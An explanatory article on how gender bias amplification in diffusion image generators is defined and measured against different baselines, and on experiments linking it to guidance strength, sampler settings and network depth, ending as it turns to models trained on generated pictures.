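# Gender bias amplification in diffusion image models and its detection before release

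## What bias amplification is and how it is calculated

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description. Many of the best-known generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. They learn to do this from very large collections of captioned pictures from the web. In those collections, most of the engineers shown are men and most of the nurses are women. A model trained on them tends to reproduce this pattern when someone asks for a picture of an engineer or a nurse.

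Image models can produce a stronger gender imbalance than their training data contains, which researchers call bias amplification. For example, women might be 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but only 10% of the engineers that the model generates. Published figures for bias amplification are hard to compare because studies differ in what they compare the generated pictures with and in how they calculate amplification from that comparison.

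### From captions to pictures

Developers train a diffusion model on pictures paired with captions, the text that accompanied each picture on the web. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, for instance, learned from English-language pairs in LAION-5B, a public dataset that contains 2.3 billion of them.

During training, a program adds random noise to a picture, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that hardly any of the picture remains visible. The model receives the noisy picture with its caption and estimates the noise. The program then compares this estimate with the noise it added and adjusts the model to make later estimates slightly better. When the noise is light, the model can rely on what is still visible, but when it is heavy, the model has little to go on except the caption, so it lowers its error by learning how pictures with such captions usually look. If the caption mentions a nurse,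 for example, a woman is the better guess. Training keeps this association because it reduces the error, so no engineer has to write it into the model.

To make a new picture, the program runs the process in reverse. A user types a prompt, the text that asks for a picture. The program starts with pure noise, the model estimates how much of its input is noise, and the program removes part of that noise. Early systems repeated this cycle about a thousand times, while newer methods can use around twenty rounds. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the picture and expands the result at the end.) Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so a single prompt can produce many different people. The share of women, meaning the percentage of usable pictures for a prompt in which the person looks like a woman, must therefore be measured over a batch of pictures, since one picture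 of a male engineer is not evidence of bias.

A separate component called a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer every round of noise removal (*Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, 2026). Developers often take the encoder ready-made from another project and leave it unchanged. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of the field by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), treats the encoder as the first place where bias can enter. If its numbers for "doctor" are already close to its numbers for men, the picture is skewed toward men before any noise is removed. This complicates measurement because the encoder learned its associations from its own training data, so a count of the pictures used to train the image model will not cover them.

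A further setting, guidance, controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. In each round the model makes one estimate with the prompt and another with a blank prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between them. Without guidance, pictures tend to be only loosely related to what the user asked for. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that guidance makes pictures match the prompt better but also makes them somewhat less varied. If guidance pulls every picture of a surgeon towards the typical surgeon, and the typical surgeon in the training pictures is a man, the minority of pictures that show women may shrink.

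Amplification is still puzzling, because training rewards a model for matching its data, and a model that matched its data perfectly would reproduce the gender shares in it. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) start from this puzzle in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. Whether a model actually amplifies a pattern depends first on what counts as the pattern.

### Biased compared with what?

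*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as the share of pictures that show an attribute minus the share expected in an ideal reference. This definition is usable but does not specify the reference, and three candidates recur in work on gender and occupations.

One possible baseline is an even split, half women and half men for every occupation. Smith and colleagues list it under its usual name, demographic parity. A second, which the survey lists as proportional representation, is the actual share of women in the job, usually taken from US Bureau of Labor Statistics data. The third is the training baseline, the share of women in the training images that match the prompt.

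Suppose that when users ask a model for "a photo of a tidekeeper", an invented occupation, 30% of the pictures it produces show women. Suppose also that women are 30% of the tidekeepers in the training pictures and 20% of those in the workforce.

| Reference | Women in the reference | Women generated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 30% | Too few women, by 20 points |
| Training baseline | 30% | 30% | No gap |
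| Labour statistics | 20% | 30% | More women than in the job, by 10 points |

The pictures are the same in every row. The first row matters to someone who wants schoolbook illustrations that do not discourage girls from tidekeeping, and the last to someone who wants a realistic street scene. The middle row matters most to anyone trying to repair the model, because it shows where the fault is. Here the model has reproduced the imbalance in its training data, so adjusting how it generates pictures would leave the cause in the data untouched.

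The same outputs can appear to exaggerate gender stereotypes or soften them, depending on the reference used. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) measured how strongly an occupation pushed FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks in sentences, towards "he" or "she". Measured against an even split between the two pronouns, the model amplified bias by about 13.7 points. Against the pairings of occupations and pronouns in English Wikipedia, part of its training text, the figure was about 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 3.1. Against US labour statistics, it was minus 12.5 points.

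Every choice of reference has problems. An even split needs no data, but it rests on a value judgement, and Smith and colleagues complain that authors seldom defend theirs. They add that a model can reach 50/50 and still serve one group badly. Labour statistics are less objective than they look, because someone has to match each prompt to an official job category. Gupta and Brown (2026) describe several difficult matches in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the US figures) or a housekeeper (about 89%), so they settled on a blended 46%. "Scientist" corresponds to a broad category with 48% women, which includes both physicists (roughly 20%) and psychologists (roughly 75%). "Babysitter" has no category of its own. US figures may also be the wrong reference for a product that people use in Lagos or Seoul.

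Calculating the training baseline requires access to the training pictures and a decision about which of them match the prompt. Most studies use a gender-neutral prompt, which asks for a person without stating or implying a gender, but many training captions mention gender. Different ways of choosing the matching pictures can change the baseline substantially, and this matters a great deal in the studies of Stable Diffusion.

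### Amplification, reproduction and reduction

Relative to the training baseline, a model can make a gender imbalance larger (bias amplification), leave it about the same (bias reproduction), or make it smaller (bias reduction, which Seshadri and colleagues call de-amplification). The survey *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that these terms, unlike most discussions of fairness, do not rest on an ideal of parity. A model that shows women in 3% of its pictures of mechanics does not amplify bias if the figure in its training pictures was also 3%.

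A finding of "no amplification" therefore does not show that a model is unbiased. Wang and Russakovsky illustrate this with COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. By their measure, it showed almost no amplification at nearly any risk cut-off, yet its false alarm rates differed between the two racial groups they compared, because it reproduced bias already in its data.

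Researchers use "amplification" in different ways. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) reports that commercial generators "amplify" stereotypes relative to labour statistics. Gupta and Brown also use labour statistics to calculate an "amplification gap", which is the generated share of women minus their share of the US workforce. In the US data, 87% of nurses and 16% of engineers are women. A model that generated 75% women for nurses and 4% for engineers would have a gap of −12 percentage points for both, although the gender imbalance would have shrunk for nurses and grown for engineers. The gap is a useful measure of the shortage of women in generated images, but it doesn't measure amplification.

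In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026) urge caution in reading the term "amplification", because a comparison with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model amplified the bias in its training data or merely replicated it. Keeping the term for comparisons with the training data, and naming the reference whenever it is something else, avoids this confusion.

### The deviation audit

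A deviation audit measures the gap between a model's output statistics and a chosen reference, and flags the gap if it exceeds a set tolerance. The research literature mostly calls such tests bias audits or bias evaluations. Here, "deviation" means a gap from a stated reference and implies nothing about who is to blame for it.

For the tidekeepers, an audit with a tolerance of 5 points would pass the model against the training baseline but flag it against labour statistics and the even split, from which it deviates in opposite directions. With a tolerance of 15 points, the audit would flag the model only against the even split. An audit result therefore means little to a reader who does not know both the reference and the tolerance.

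Smith and colleagues distinguish "target fairness", where a study names an ideal and measures the distance to it, from "threshold fairness", where it also states how much distance is acceptable and applies a pass-or-fail rule. They found that many published evaluations used target fairness, but clear cases of threshold fairness were rare. They argue that without a threshold, any narrowing of a gap can be presented as success. They also want the rule to allow for chance, since two batches of pictures from one model rarely give exactly the same gender split. As an example of a stated range, they cite 2023 work by Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi, in which only 8 of 43 occupations came within plus or minus 5% of US workforce figures.

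### The usual formula

Most of this work builds on a measure that is older than today's image generators. *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) studied programs that label photographs. In one task, the program had to name the activity in a picture and say who was performing it, using about 60,000 photographs covering 212 activities. In the training pictures of cooking, 66% of the cooks were women. When the trained program labelled new photographs, 84% of the people it identified as cooking were women. Across all activities, the existing imbalance grew by an average of 5 percentage points. The average was 7.2 points for activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the training pictures. A second task, with 66 kinds of object, gave an average of 3.6 points. The paper also includes an early check similar to the deviation audit. With a tolerance of 5 points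 around the training share, 154 activities fell outside, and the paper's proposed correction reduced this to 107.

Amplification is easier to explain in a labelling program than in an image generator. A labeller must give one answer for each photograph, and when the person is small or turned away, "woman" is the safer guess for a cook. Many such guesses together exaggerate the share of women among cooks. Wang and Russakovsky later adjusted the cut-off for answering "man" in the object task so that the program gave that answer about as often as men appeared, and the measured amplification fell from 4 points to 0.1. An image generator has no cut-off of that kind. It samples from a range of possible pictures, and in principle a quarter of its samples can show women if a quarter of the training pictures did. The 2017 result therefore gives no direct reason to expect amplification in diffusion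 models, and separate evidence is needed to establish it there.

What did carry over is the arithmetic. Seshadri and colleagues adapted it to generated pictures. Let T be the share of women in the training pictures for an occupation and G the share of women in the generated pictures, both as percentages. Then

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The vertical bars make the distance positive in either direction. The first term is how far the generated pictures are from an even split, and the second is how far the training pictures are from one. A positive A means amplification, a negative A means reduction, and an A of about zero should mean reproduction of the training pictures' bias.

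For the engineers, T is 25 and G is 10. The generated pictures are 40 points from an even split and the training pictures 25, so A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula also works for occupations in which women are the majority. For the cooks, T is 66 and G is 84, so A is 34 − 16 = 18 points.

The amplification figure is in percentage points, but some authors prefer a relative figure. Contreras divides one distance from parity by the other and reports the percentage increase. For the same pictures of engineers, the distance grows from 25 points to 40, so an amplification of 15 points becomes an increase of 60%. The relative figure becomes unstable when the reference is close to parity. A move from 48% women to 40% is only 8 points, but it is a 400% increase by the relative method because the distance from parity grows from 2 points to 10.

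A can also mislead because it has a ceiling. If women are 4% of the firefighters in the training pictures, A cannot exceed 4 points, since their share of the generated pictures cannot drop below zero. The more lopsided an occupation's training pictures are, the lower its maximum A.

### Where the formula goes wrong

Suppose that 60% of the training pictures for some occupation show women and only 40% of the generated pictures do. The model has turned a female majority into a male one, but both shares are 10 points from an even split, so A is 10 − 10 = 0, and a table of results would list the occupation as faithfully reproduced. Among the dentists that Seshadri and colleagues examined, women were 58.6% in the training pictures and 41.4% in the pictures from one prompt, so A is also zero. A larger reversal can even score as amplification. Supervisors went from 65.2% women to 18.3%, which gives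 an A of 16.5 points, although the model reversed the original majority rather than strengthening it.

Because of this difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues excluded from their averages every occupation whose majority gender in the generated images differed from that in the training data. Five occupations switched majority with all four prompts and in both versions of the model. Excluding such occupations keeps the average meaningful, but it also removes some of the largest departures from the training data, which an audit that did the same would miss.

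Averaging A across occupations lets amplification in one cancel reduction in another. Suppose women make up 30% of the training pictures for each of two occupations, and the model generates 15% women for one and 45% for the other. A is 15 points for the first and minus 15 for the second, so the mean is zero. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the absolute size of the shift, |G − T|, which is 15 points in both cases and therefore averages 15. Their measure also does not depend on the ideal share, because subtracting the same ideal from G and T leaves the difference between them unchanged. However, it does not distinguish amplification from reduction. They caution that an average over attributes can still mask individual biases, and they justify using one partly by noting that most of the attributes they studied were things like colour and texture.

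### Directional measures

The sign problem comes partly from the absolute values. In the original 2017 version, Zhao and colleagues measured how much the share of the majority gender in the training pictures had risen. For the occupation that went from 60% women to 40%, that method gives minus 20. Wang and Russakovsky showed that it has a different defect, because it defines the majority as more than 50% even when the dataset as a whole is far from balanced.

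For example, men were 56% of the people pictured with ovens in the object task's photographs, so the 2017 measure classified ovens as a male-leaning object. But men were around 71% of the people in the dataset overall, so ovens were associated with women relative to that baseline. The trained program then lowered the share of men among its oven pictures by 10 percentage points. The measure recorded this as a reduction in bias, although it strengthened the association between women and ovens.

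Wang and Russakovsky replaced the fixed 50% with the base rate, the share of each gender in the whole dataset. For one occupation and two genders, their rule reduces to comparing T with W, the base rate for women. If T is above W, the occupation leans female in the training data, and the score is G − T. If T is below W, it leans male, and the score is T − G. With a base rate of 50%, the engineers still score 15, and the occupation that flipped from 60% to 40% scores −20 instead of zero.

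When the base rate is far from even, the two methods can contradict each other. Suppose women are 30% of all people in the training pictures, 40% of those in some occupation, and 45% of those in the generated pictures of that occupation. The usual formula gives 5 − 10 = −5, a reduction, because the generated pictures are closer to an even split. The directional rule gives 45 − 40 = +5, an amplification, because women's share of the occupation was already above the 30% base rate and has risen further. The better method depends on whether the concern is imbalance itself or the strength of the link between a job and a gender.

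The word "directional" in the paper's title refers to which way the influence runs. A labelling program can misread the activity because of the person's gender, or misread the gender because of the activity. In the data of Zhao and colleagues, the share of men among pictures with keyboards rose from 70% to 83%. Wang and Russakovsky separated the two kinds of error and found that the program recognised keyboards too seldom when the person was a man and called people "men" too often when there was a keyboard, so the rise came from the gender prediction. When the prompt to an image generator names the occupation, only the occupation can influence the gender, so half of their scheme does not apply. Later work has extended the idea to several attributes at once. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) traces how these measures developed and adds one for programs that write captions.

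A directional score still obscures some differences. If the base rate is 50%, a fall from 80% women to 60% and a fall from 60% to 40% both give minus 20, though only the second reverses the majority. Positive and negative scores also cancel in an average, as they do with A, which is why Wang and Russakovsky recommend that researchers report each pairing separately. It is probably safest to report G and T for every occupation alongside any summary score.

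### The share of bias-aligned pictures

Researchers who build their own training sets can measure bias more simply, as the share of pictures that fit a stereotype. They choose the stereotyped pairings in advance, such as male surgeons and female nurses. Pictures that fit these pairings are called bias-aligned, and pictures of female surgeons and male nurses are called bias-conflicting.

Roos and colleagues decide beforehand which pairings of label and gender count as bias-aligned. In one of their datasets, 95% of the faces labeled "young" are female and 95% of those labeled "old" are male, so the bias-aligned share of the training data is 95% by construction. To measure the share for a trained model, they generate many pictures for each label, have a program or a person judge each one, and count those that are bias-aligned. If the share is 97%, the model has amplified the bias by 2 points,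 and if it is 90%, the model has reduced the bias by 5. Because the pairings are fixed, a change from 60% to 40% is recorded as a 20-point fall even though the majority has flipped. Averaging over several labels can still hide changes in opposite directions.

The method requires knowing the share of each gender in the training data. No such figure is available for web-scale data, and Roos and colleagues did not try to estimate one for Stable Diffusion. They tested only whether changing the settings changed the share in the generated images.

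### What "woman" and "man" mean in these figures

All of these measures use perceived gender, the gender that a viewer or a program infers from a picture, and nearly all studies record it only as woman or man. Contreras observes that generated people have no gender identity, only a presentation. The training pictures, however, show real people, some of whom would describe their gender differently from the label, and some of whom are neither women nor men. Seshadri and colleagues chose not to guess at non-binary gender from appearance, because a wrong guess would misrepresent an already marginalised group.

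The choice also affects which pictures count. The same team kept only pictures with a single face to which their gender classifier assigned a perceived gender with at least 90% confidence. This tends to exclude people of ambiguous appearance from both the training and the generated pictures. If a model produced far fewer such people than its training data contained, G and T could both stay the same, and the difference would not affect the result of any formula above.

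## Experiments in which the training mix is known

To find out why some models are more biased than their training data, researchers train small models on pictures whose mix they have set or counted themselves, so they know the training baseline exactly.

In these experiments, the clearest cause of amplification is guidance, the setting that makes an image follow the prompt more closely. With guidance off, most of the small models stay close to their training mix. The procedure for removing noise also affects amplification. Network depth may also matter, but two studies of the same face dataset produced conflicting results.

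### Training sets with a known bias

Many of these experiments use handwritten digits instead of people. The digit represents the occupation and a colour represents gender. This helps because a program can identify a colour almost without error, whereas gender classifiers make mistakes.

In Biased MNIST, one of the datasets Roos and colleagues used, each digit has its own background colour, such as red for 0 and green for 1. At a bias of 90%, nine in ten zeros have a red background and the rest have one of the other colours. They also used a version with only two digits and, to study two biases at once, another in which the left and right halves of the background have separate colours.

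The paper gives inconsistent figures for the bias in its dataset of young and old faces. The bias-aligned share is 95% in the text and in the chart for one sampler (the procedure that removes the noise), but 99.5% in the charts for the standard sampler. The difference matters because a model trained on the 99.5% version could amplify the bias by at most half a percentage point.

*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a training mix that leaves more room for change. Each training image shows a red or green digit. The share of red rises in even steps from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and is 50% overall.

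For real faces, several teams use CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labeled for 40 attributes, including gender. The researchers did not choose its gender mix, but they can count it from the labels as 58.32% women and 41.68% men.

### With guidance off

When Kim and colleagues switched guidance off, the share of red for each digit differed by about 2 points from its share in the training data. The gap grew as they increased guidance.

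Zhang and colleagues found something similar with faces. They trained models on CelebA without prompts or labels, to keep guidance out of the comparison, and generated 10,000 pictures at a time. For a group of clear-cut attributes that includes gender, the shares in generated and real pictures differed by an average of 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as "big nose" or "young", the average difference was at least 3.25 points. Three training runs from different random starts produced roughly the same shares.

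The gap is small partly because Zhang and colleagues tried two samplers and chose the one with the smaller shifts. They wanted to test the less biased pictures. Still, the result shows that a diffusion model can learn a gender mix from its data and reproduce it almost exactly.

### How guidance exaggerates a difference

In each round, guidance combines the model's two estimates, one with the prompt and one with a blank prompt:

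guided estimate = estimate with prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate with blank prompt)

The number w sets the strength of guidance, and w = 0 turns it off. Many image tools show w + 1 instead and call it the guidance scale, so a scale of 1 means guidance is off, and Stable Diffusion 1.5's default of 7.5 means w = 6.5.

Each estimate indicates which small change would make the picture more probable. In mathematical terms, it gives the slope of the logarithm of the probability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the guided estimate steers towards pictures with a probability proportional to

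p(picture | job) × [p(picture | job) / p(picture)]^w

The term in square brackets measures how much more common a picture is among pictures of that job than among pictures in general. Guidance favours whatever is distinctive about the job, so if men are more common among engineers than among people in general, it favours male engineers just as it favours hard hats.

A rough estimate of the effect on gender comes from replacing "picture" with "gender" in the formula:

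share of gender g is proportional to p(g | job) × [p(g | job) / p(g)]^w

Suppose that a model has learned the training mix perfectly, that men are 75% of the engineers in the training pictures and 50% of all the people in them, and that w = 1. The figure for men is 0.75 × (0.75 / 0.50) = 1.125, and the figure for women is 0.25 × (0.25 / 0.50) = 0.125. The two add up to 1.25, so guidance alone raises men's share of the engineers from 75% in the training pictures to 1.125 / 1.25 = 90% in the generated ones.

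The same calculation gives very different results for other jobs, depending on the overall mix:

| Women in the job (training) | Women overall (training) | Women generated, w = 1 | Women generated, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 40% | 30% | 51% | 62% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 70% | 49% | 38% |

In the second row, women are a minority in the job but more common there than in the data as a whole, so guidance raises their share to 51%. In the last row, guidance turns a female majority into a minority. Guidance therefore exaggerates departures from the overall mix rather than from an even split. The usual amplification formula measures distance from 50%, so it would show bias in the second row falling by about 9 points at w = 1, even though the link between women and the job has become stronger.

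The approximation rests on three assumptions. First, the model must have learned both the mix for the job and the overall mix correctly, and a blank prompt must produce the overall mix. Second, within each gender, every picture must be equally distinctive of the job. But a woman in a hard hat beside a bridge may be more typical of engineers than a man at a desk, and guidance would then favour her picture. Third, the sampler must reach the target distribution. Kim and colleagues distinguish this distribution from the generated pictures, and they prove that the two have the same group shares only in a simplified case.

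At high guidance scales, the approximation greatly overstates the amplification. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default scale of 7.5, it predicts about one woman among 3,800 engineers and nearly every occupation close to 100% men or 100% women. Kim and colleagues used that model to generate pictures for 33 occupations at five scales, from 2.5 to 12.5. Even at the scale with the largest imbalance, the share of women was on average 32.5 percentage points from an even split, well below the maximum of 50. The formula is useful for the direction of the effect and for weak guidance, but not for predicting the output of a commercial system.

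### Evidence that guidance is the cause

The digit experiments support the predicted direction of the shift. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, about two thirds of the shift in colour happened between the two lowest guidance scales. The approximation also gives the largest increase first. The share of men among the engineers rises from 75% to 90% at w = 1, then to 96% and 99%, with smaller increases because it is approaching 100%.

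They also varied the guidance while keeping the diffusion model fixed. They used an older form of guidance, in which a separate classifier recognises the digit and steers the picture towards it. One classifier was trained on the original digits and another on digits with the colour shares reversed. The colour shares in the model's pictures shifted in opposite directions with the two classifiers. This is strong evidence that the shift comes from the guidance and not from a general tendency of diffusion models to favour majorities.

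In the ten-digit version of Roos and colleagues' data, 90% of the nines in the training set were grey, which lies in the middle of the colour range and close to the average of all the backgrounds. With guidance at w = 12, none of the generated nines they show were grey, because guidance pushed the colours away from the average. They concluded that this dataset was unsuitable for studying guidance and switched to two digits, one red and one green. In the two-digit data, bias rose with guidance, from below the level in the training data when guidance was weak to above it when guidance was strong. The faces followed the same pattern, though amplification there had a ceiling of half a point.

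Kim and colleagues used a classifier to steer a CelebA face model towards smiling or blond people. As guidance rose from 0 to 13, the share of women varied by 20.6 points for smiling and 39.2 points for blond hair. The blond figure overstates amplification, because part of it is an accurate response to the request. The model was steered only through guidance, so at zero it produced faces with any hair colour. Moving from all faces to blond ones should raise the share of women, since fewer than 1% of CelebA pictures show a blond man.

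### The number of steps and added noise

Even at the same guidance strength, the same trained model can produce different shares of women if users change how many steps it takes to remove the noise or whether it adds fresh noise along the way.

Roos and colleagues found that changing the number of steps between 500 and 1,000 did not amplify the bias in the face dataset when they used the standard sampler without guidance. This is weak evidence because the training bias was already 99.5%, according to the charts for that sampler, and could hardly increase. The number of steps also made no difference in their digit results, which are more informative because the training bias was 90%. Those results used no guidance and a sampler that adds no fresh noise.

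The result changed when Roos and colleagues added fresh noise during generation. The generated digits showed less bias than the training data with few steps and more with many steps. The same happened with faces when the training bias was 95%, although the change was only a few points. Bias also rose with the amount of added noise. They had expected noise to reduce bias by leading the model to rarer pictures.

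Fresh noise mattered only in the middle of the process, when the background colour was becoming fixed. It had almost no effect at the very start, when the picture was still nearly pure noise, or near the end, when only details remained. On a noise scale that starts at 80, a viewer could usually guess the final colour once the noise had fallen to about 15. Roos and colleagues did not repeat this test with faces, so it is unclear whether gender becomes fixed at a similar point.

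They suggest that most paths from noise to picture lead to a stereotyped result, so a picture that added noise pushes off its path will probably end up stereotyped. They also suggest that taking few steps introduces numerical errors, which happen to produce rarer pictures. Both explanations are guesses. In theory, if a model's estimates were exact and the steps small enough, adding noise would not change the final mix. The amplification they saw presumably reflects small errors in what the model learned, which build up as the program adds more noise.

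Roos and colleagues also tested a full-sized system, Stable Diffusion 2.1. They asked it for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and changed only the number of steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so the share of women fell from about one in 20 to about one in 77. Each setting produced between 673 and 7,127 usable pictures. Even with 673, chance would move a share this lopsided by only about 1 point either way, so it doesn't explain the 3.8-point rise. A score for picture quality stopped improving early on, while the share of men continued to rise.

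This result does not show amplification without a training baseline. The model amplified the bias at every setting if 90% of the lawyers in the training pictures were men, but reduced it at every setting if 99% were. The result does show that the gender share in a trained model's images varies with the settings. Roos and colleagues argue that the share at a very large number of steps comes closest to what the model has learned, but most people use far fewer steps. An audit that does not fix these settings could get a different answer each time.

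### Do deeper networks amplify more?

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) look for the cause of amplification in the network itself. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, they argue that a network with more layers of compression favours majorities even without guidance.

They picture the trained model as a landscape with valleys. Each valley is a training picture or a blend of several, and generating a picture is like letting a ball roll from a random starting point to the bottom of a valley. A deeper network compresses pictures further and keeps only their more abstract features. In their account, this smooths the landscape and merges neighbouring valleys into one wide valley. They argue that if a merged valley contains six pictures of women and four of men, a ball that rolls into it will produce a picture of a woman almost every time, rather than six times in ten.

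They compare this to guessing a person's answer to a question by asking the neighbours. Asking only the nearest neighbour will sometimes give you the minority answer, but going with the majority of the nearest 300 almost never will.

Their first test used models trained only on the digits 6 and 9, in mixes from 60/40 to 90/10. The shallowest model, with two encoding blocks (the parts of the network that compress the picture), roughly matched the training mix. Models with three to six blocks produced fewer and fewer of the minority digit. They then trained models of different depths on CelebA, again without prompts, and generated 10,000 pictures:

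| Encoding blocks | Men in the generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.33% |
| 2, with a much larger network | 40.85% |
| 3 | 39.18% |
| 4 | 37.22% |
| 5 | 30.36% |
| 6 | 28.85% |

Men are 41.68% of the training data, so the deepest model amplified the imbalance by about 12.8 points. With 10,000 pictures, chance could explain about 1 point. The larger two-block network is a control for size. In the digit test, a network of this kind had almost as many parameters as the six-block network but behaved like the small two-block one. On CelebA, the larger two-block network's result was also close to the training mix, so size alone does not explain the effect.

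The deeper models also produced more varied pictures. A standard measure of visual variety rose from 22.91 for the shallowest model to 29.12 for the deepest, while the share of men fell by more than a quarter. A developer who checked only variety would have judged the deepest model the best.

### Problems with the depth argument

The experiment is more convincing than the proof. Hakemi and colleagues claim that the landscape becomes smoother if each layer is "contractive", meaning that it brings points closer together, and they define the new landscape by running the layer in reverse. But under this definition, a layer that halves every distance makes the landscape less smooth. The hills keep their height but stand half as far apart, so the slopes are steeper and the curvature is four times as great. To smooth the landscape, a layer would also have to lose information, so that it averages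 over pictures that it maps to the same point. Deep networks may well do this, but the definition does not include it.

The argument that merged valleys lead to a biased result has a similar gap, because it assumes that the majority takes nearly all of each merged valley. The paper's own results on faces show a milder effect, with a 58% majority growing to 71%.

The results of Zhang and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with a general rule. They trained models on the same face collection, also without guidance, and found only small shifts for clear-cut attributes such as gender. Their large model shifted less than their small one. They enlarged their models by widening the layers rather than adding more, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. But the other study's effect of almost 13 points for gender is far larger than their average of 0.71 points across a group of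 attributes that includes gender. The difference could come from depth, the sampler, the length of training or some other choice. Settling this would require varying the depth in an otherwise fixed set-up, with several training runs for each depth.

The result also may not apply to the systems people use. The models in these tests use no prompts or guidance, and each was trained on a single narrow collection. When Hakemi and colleagues bypassed the most compressed part of Stable Diffusion 1.5's network, the pictures for "an actress", "a queen" and "a woman" looked increasingly alike. They did not count women and men with and without the bypass, so the experiment provides little evidence about gender shares. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 use a transformer, a different type of network for which the number of encoding blocks is not a natural measure of depth.

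### Guidance in full-sized systems

The evidence on guidance generalizes better, because Kim and colleagues repeated their measurements on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, a recent generator from Black Forest Labs. These tests can show how the share of women changes as guidance increases, but not whether the models amplify bias relative to their training data, because nobody outside the companies knows the training mix.

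As FLUX.2's guidance scale rose from 1 (off) to 5, the share of women within each of the 33 occupations varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points. The direction of change depended on the starting share, as the approximation implies, but the turning point was about 63% women rather than 50%. Occupations above that point at the low setting tended to gain women, and those below it tended to lose them. For Stable Diffusion 3, the turning point was about 61%.

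According to the formula, the turning point should equal the share of women that the model produces for a blank prompt. Turning points above 60% would mean that both models produce more women than men when the prompt is blank. Kim and colleagues tested this by shifting the blank prompt's numbers towards "male", which moved the turning points to 50% for FLUX.2 and 52% for Stable Diffusion 3. They changed nothing else, so this is good evidence that the blank prompt affects the gender of people in pictures generated from other prompts.

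For an occupation with 50% women in a model whose blank prompt gives 63% women, the formula gives 63% men at w = 1. A developer who adds pictures of women to the training data, or filters out pictures of men, could therefore make the blank prompt lean towards women and so make many occupations look more male when guidance is on. Kim and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, but they cannot check because neither model's training data is public.

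It would also explain why guidance affected mostly male and mostly female jobs differently. In a test using 25 occupations and four prompt wordings, guidance in FLUX.2 strengthened the majority reported in US labour statistics in 96.2% of cases for mostly male jobs, but in only 39.6% for mostly female jobs. In Stable Diffusion 3 the figures were much closer, at 75.0% and 70.8%.

Retraining that reduces gender bias at one guidance scale may not do so at others. Kim and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that other researchers had retrained to show women and men more evenly at the default scale of 7.5. The share of women in its images still varied by an average of 19.3 percentage points across scales from 2.5 to 12.5.

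### Separating the text encoder from the rest

Even with guidance off, an imbalance could come from the text encoder or from the diffusion stage that follows it. In *Generated Bias*, Mandal, Leavy and Little (2024) tried to separate these two sources in DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 2.

Their method relies on CLIP, a model that converts both text and pictures into lists of numbers and places related items close together. They measured how close an item such as "engineer" lies to male examples and subtracted how close it lies to female ones. A positive score means that the item leans male. They calculated this score for text compared with text, for pictures compared with pictures, and for two mixtures of pictures and text. From these they defined two measures:

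diffusion bias = | |picture–picture score| − |text–text score| |

bias amplification = | (sum of the two mixed scores) / (2 × text–text score) |

For DALL-E 2, amplification averaged 1.47 for male-dominated jobs, sports, objects and scenes, and 10.0 for female-dominated ones. For Stable Diffusion 2, the female-dominated average was 11.25. The summary lists a male-dominated average of 3.15 for that model, which must be an error because the highest single value is 2.87. The individual values average about 1.7.

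Mandal and colleagues conclude that the diffusion process itself contributes to bias and that models amplify bias most in female-dominated categories. Their measures are too unreliable to support either conclusion. Amplification is a ratio that becomes very large when the text score is close to zero. In DALL-E 2, gymnastics and librarians had the same diffusion bias, 0.05, but their amplification figures were 26.06 and 4.19. The high average for female-dominated categories may mostly reflect text scores near zero. Diffusion bias is an absolute value, so it does not show whether the diffusion stage added bias or removed it.

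Using CLIP to measure bias is also a problem. Mandal and colleagues chose it because both generators use CLIP to read prompts, which they say avoids bringing in outside bias. But if CLIP itself associates kitchens with women, it will score a picture of a kitchen as female whoever is standing in it, and the scores will mix the generator's bias with CLIP's own. The study also compares pictures with text scores, so its "amplification" is not measured against the training pictures. It used only 20 pictures per item.

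Kim and colleagues instead use ordinary gender shares and split the total gap from a chosen reference into the part already present at a fixed guidance scale and the part that appears when the scale changes. Suppose women are 25% of the engineers in the training data, 23% of those generated with guidance off and 10% with guidance on. The model then accounts for 2 points of the gap and guidance for 13. This split is easier to interpret and check, but the 2 points combine the effects of the text encoder and the diffusion network. Separating them would require something like swapping the encoder while keeping the rest of the system fixed.

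### Later models trained on generated pictures

Generated pictures now circulate on the web, where developers collect training data. If each generation of models amplified the bias of the one before, even a small increase could compound. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) investigated part of this risk in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make a new picture for each caption in two collections of captioned photographs, then replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the photographs with generated pictures.

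Chen and colleagues trained OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP that matches pictures with text, on the larger collection of about 2.8 million pictures. They trained two programs that write captions on the smaller collection, so none of the later models in this study were image generators.

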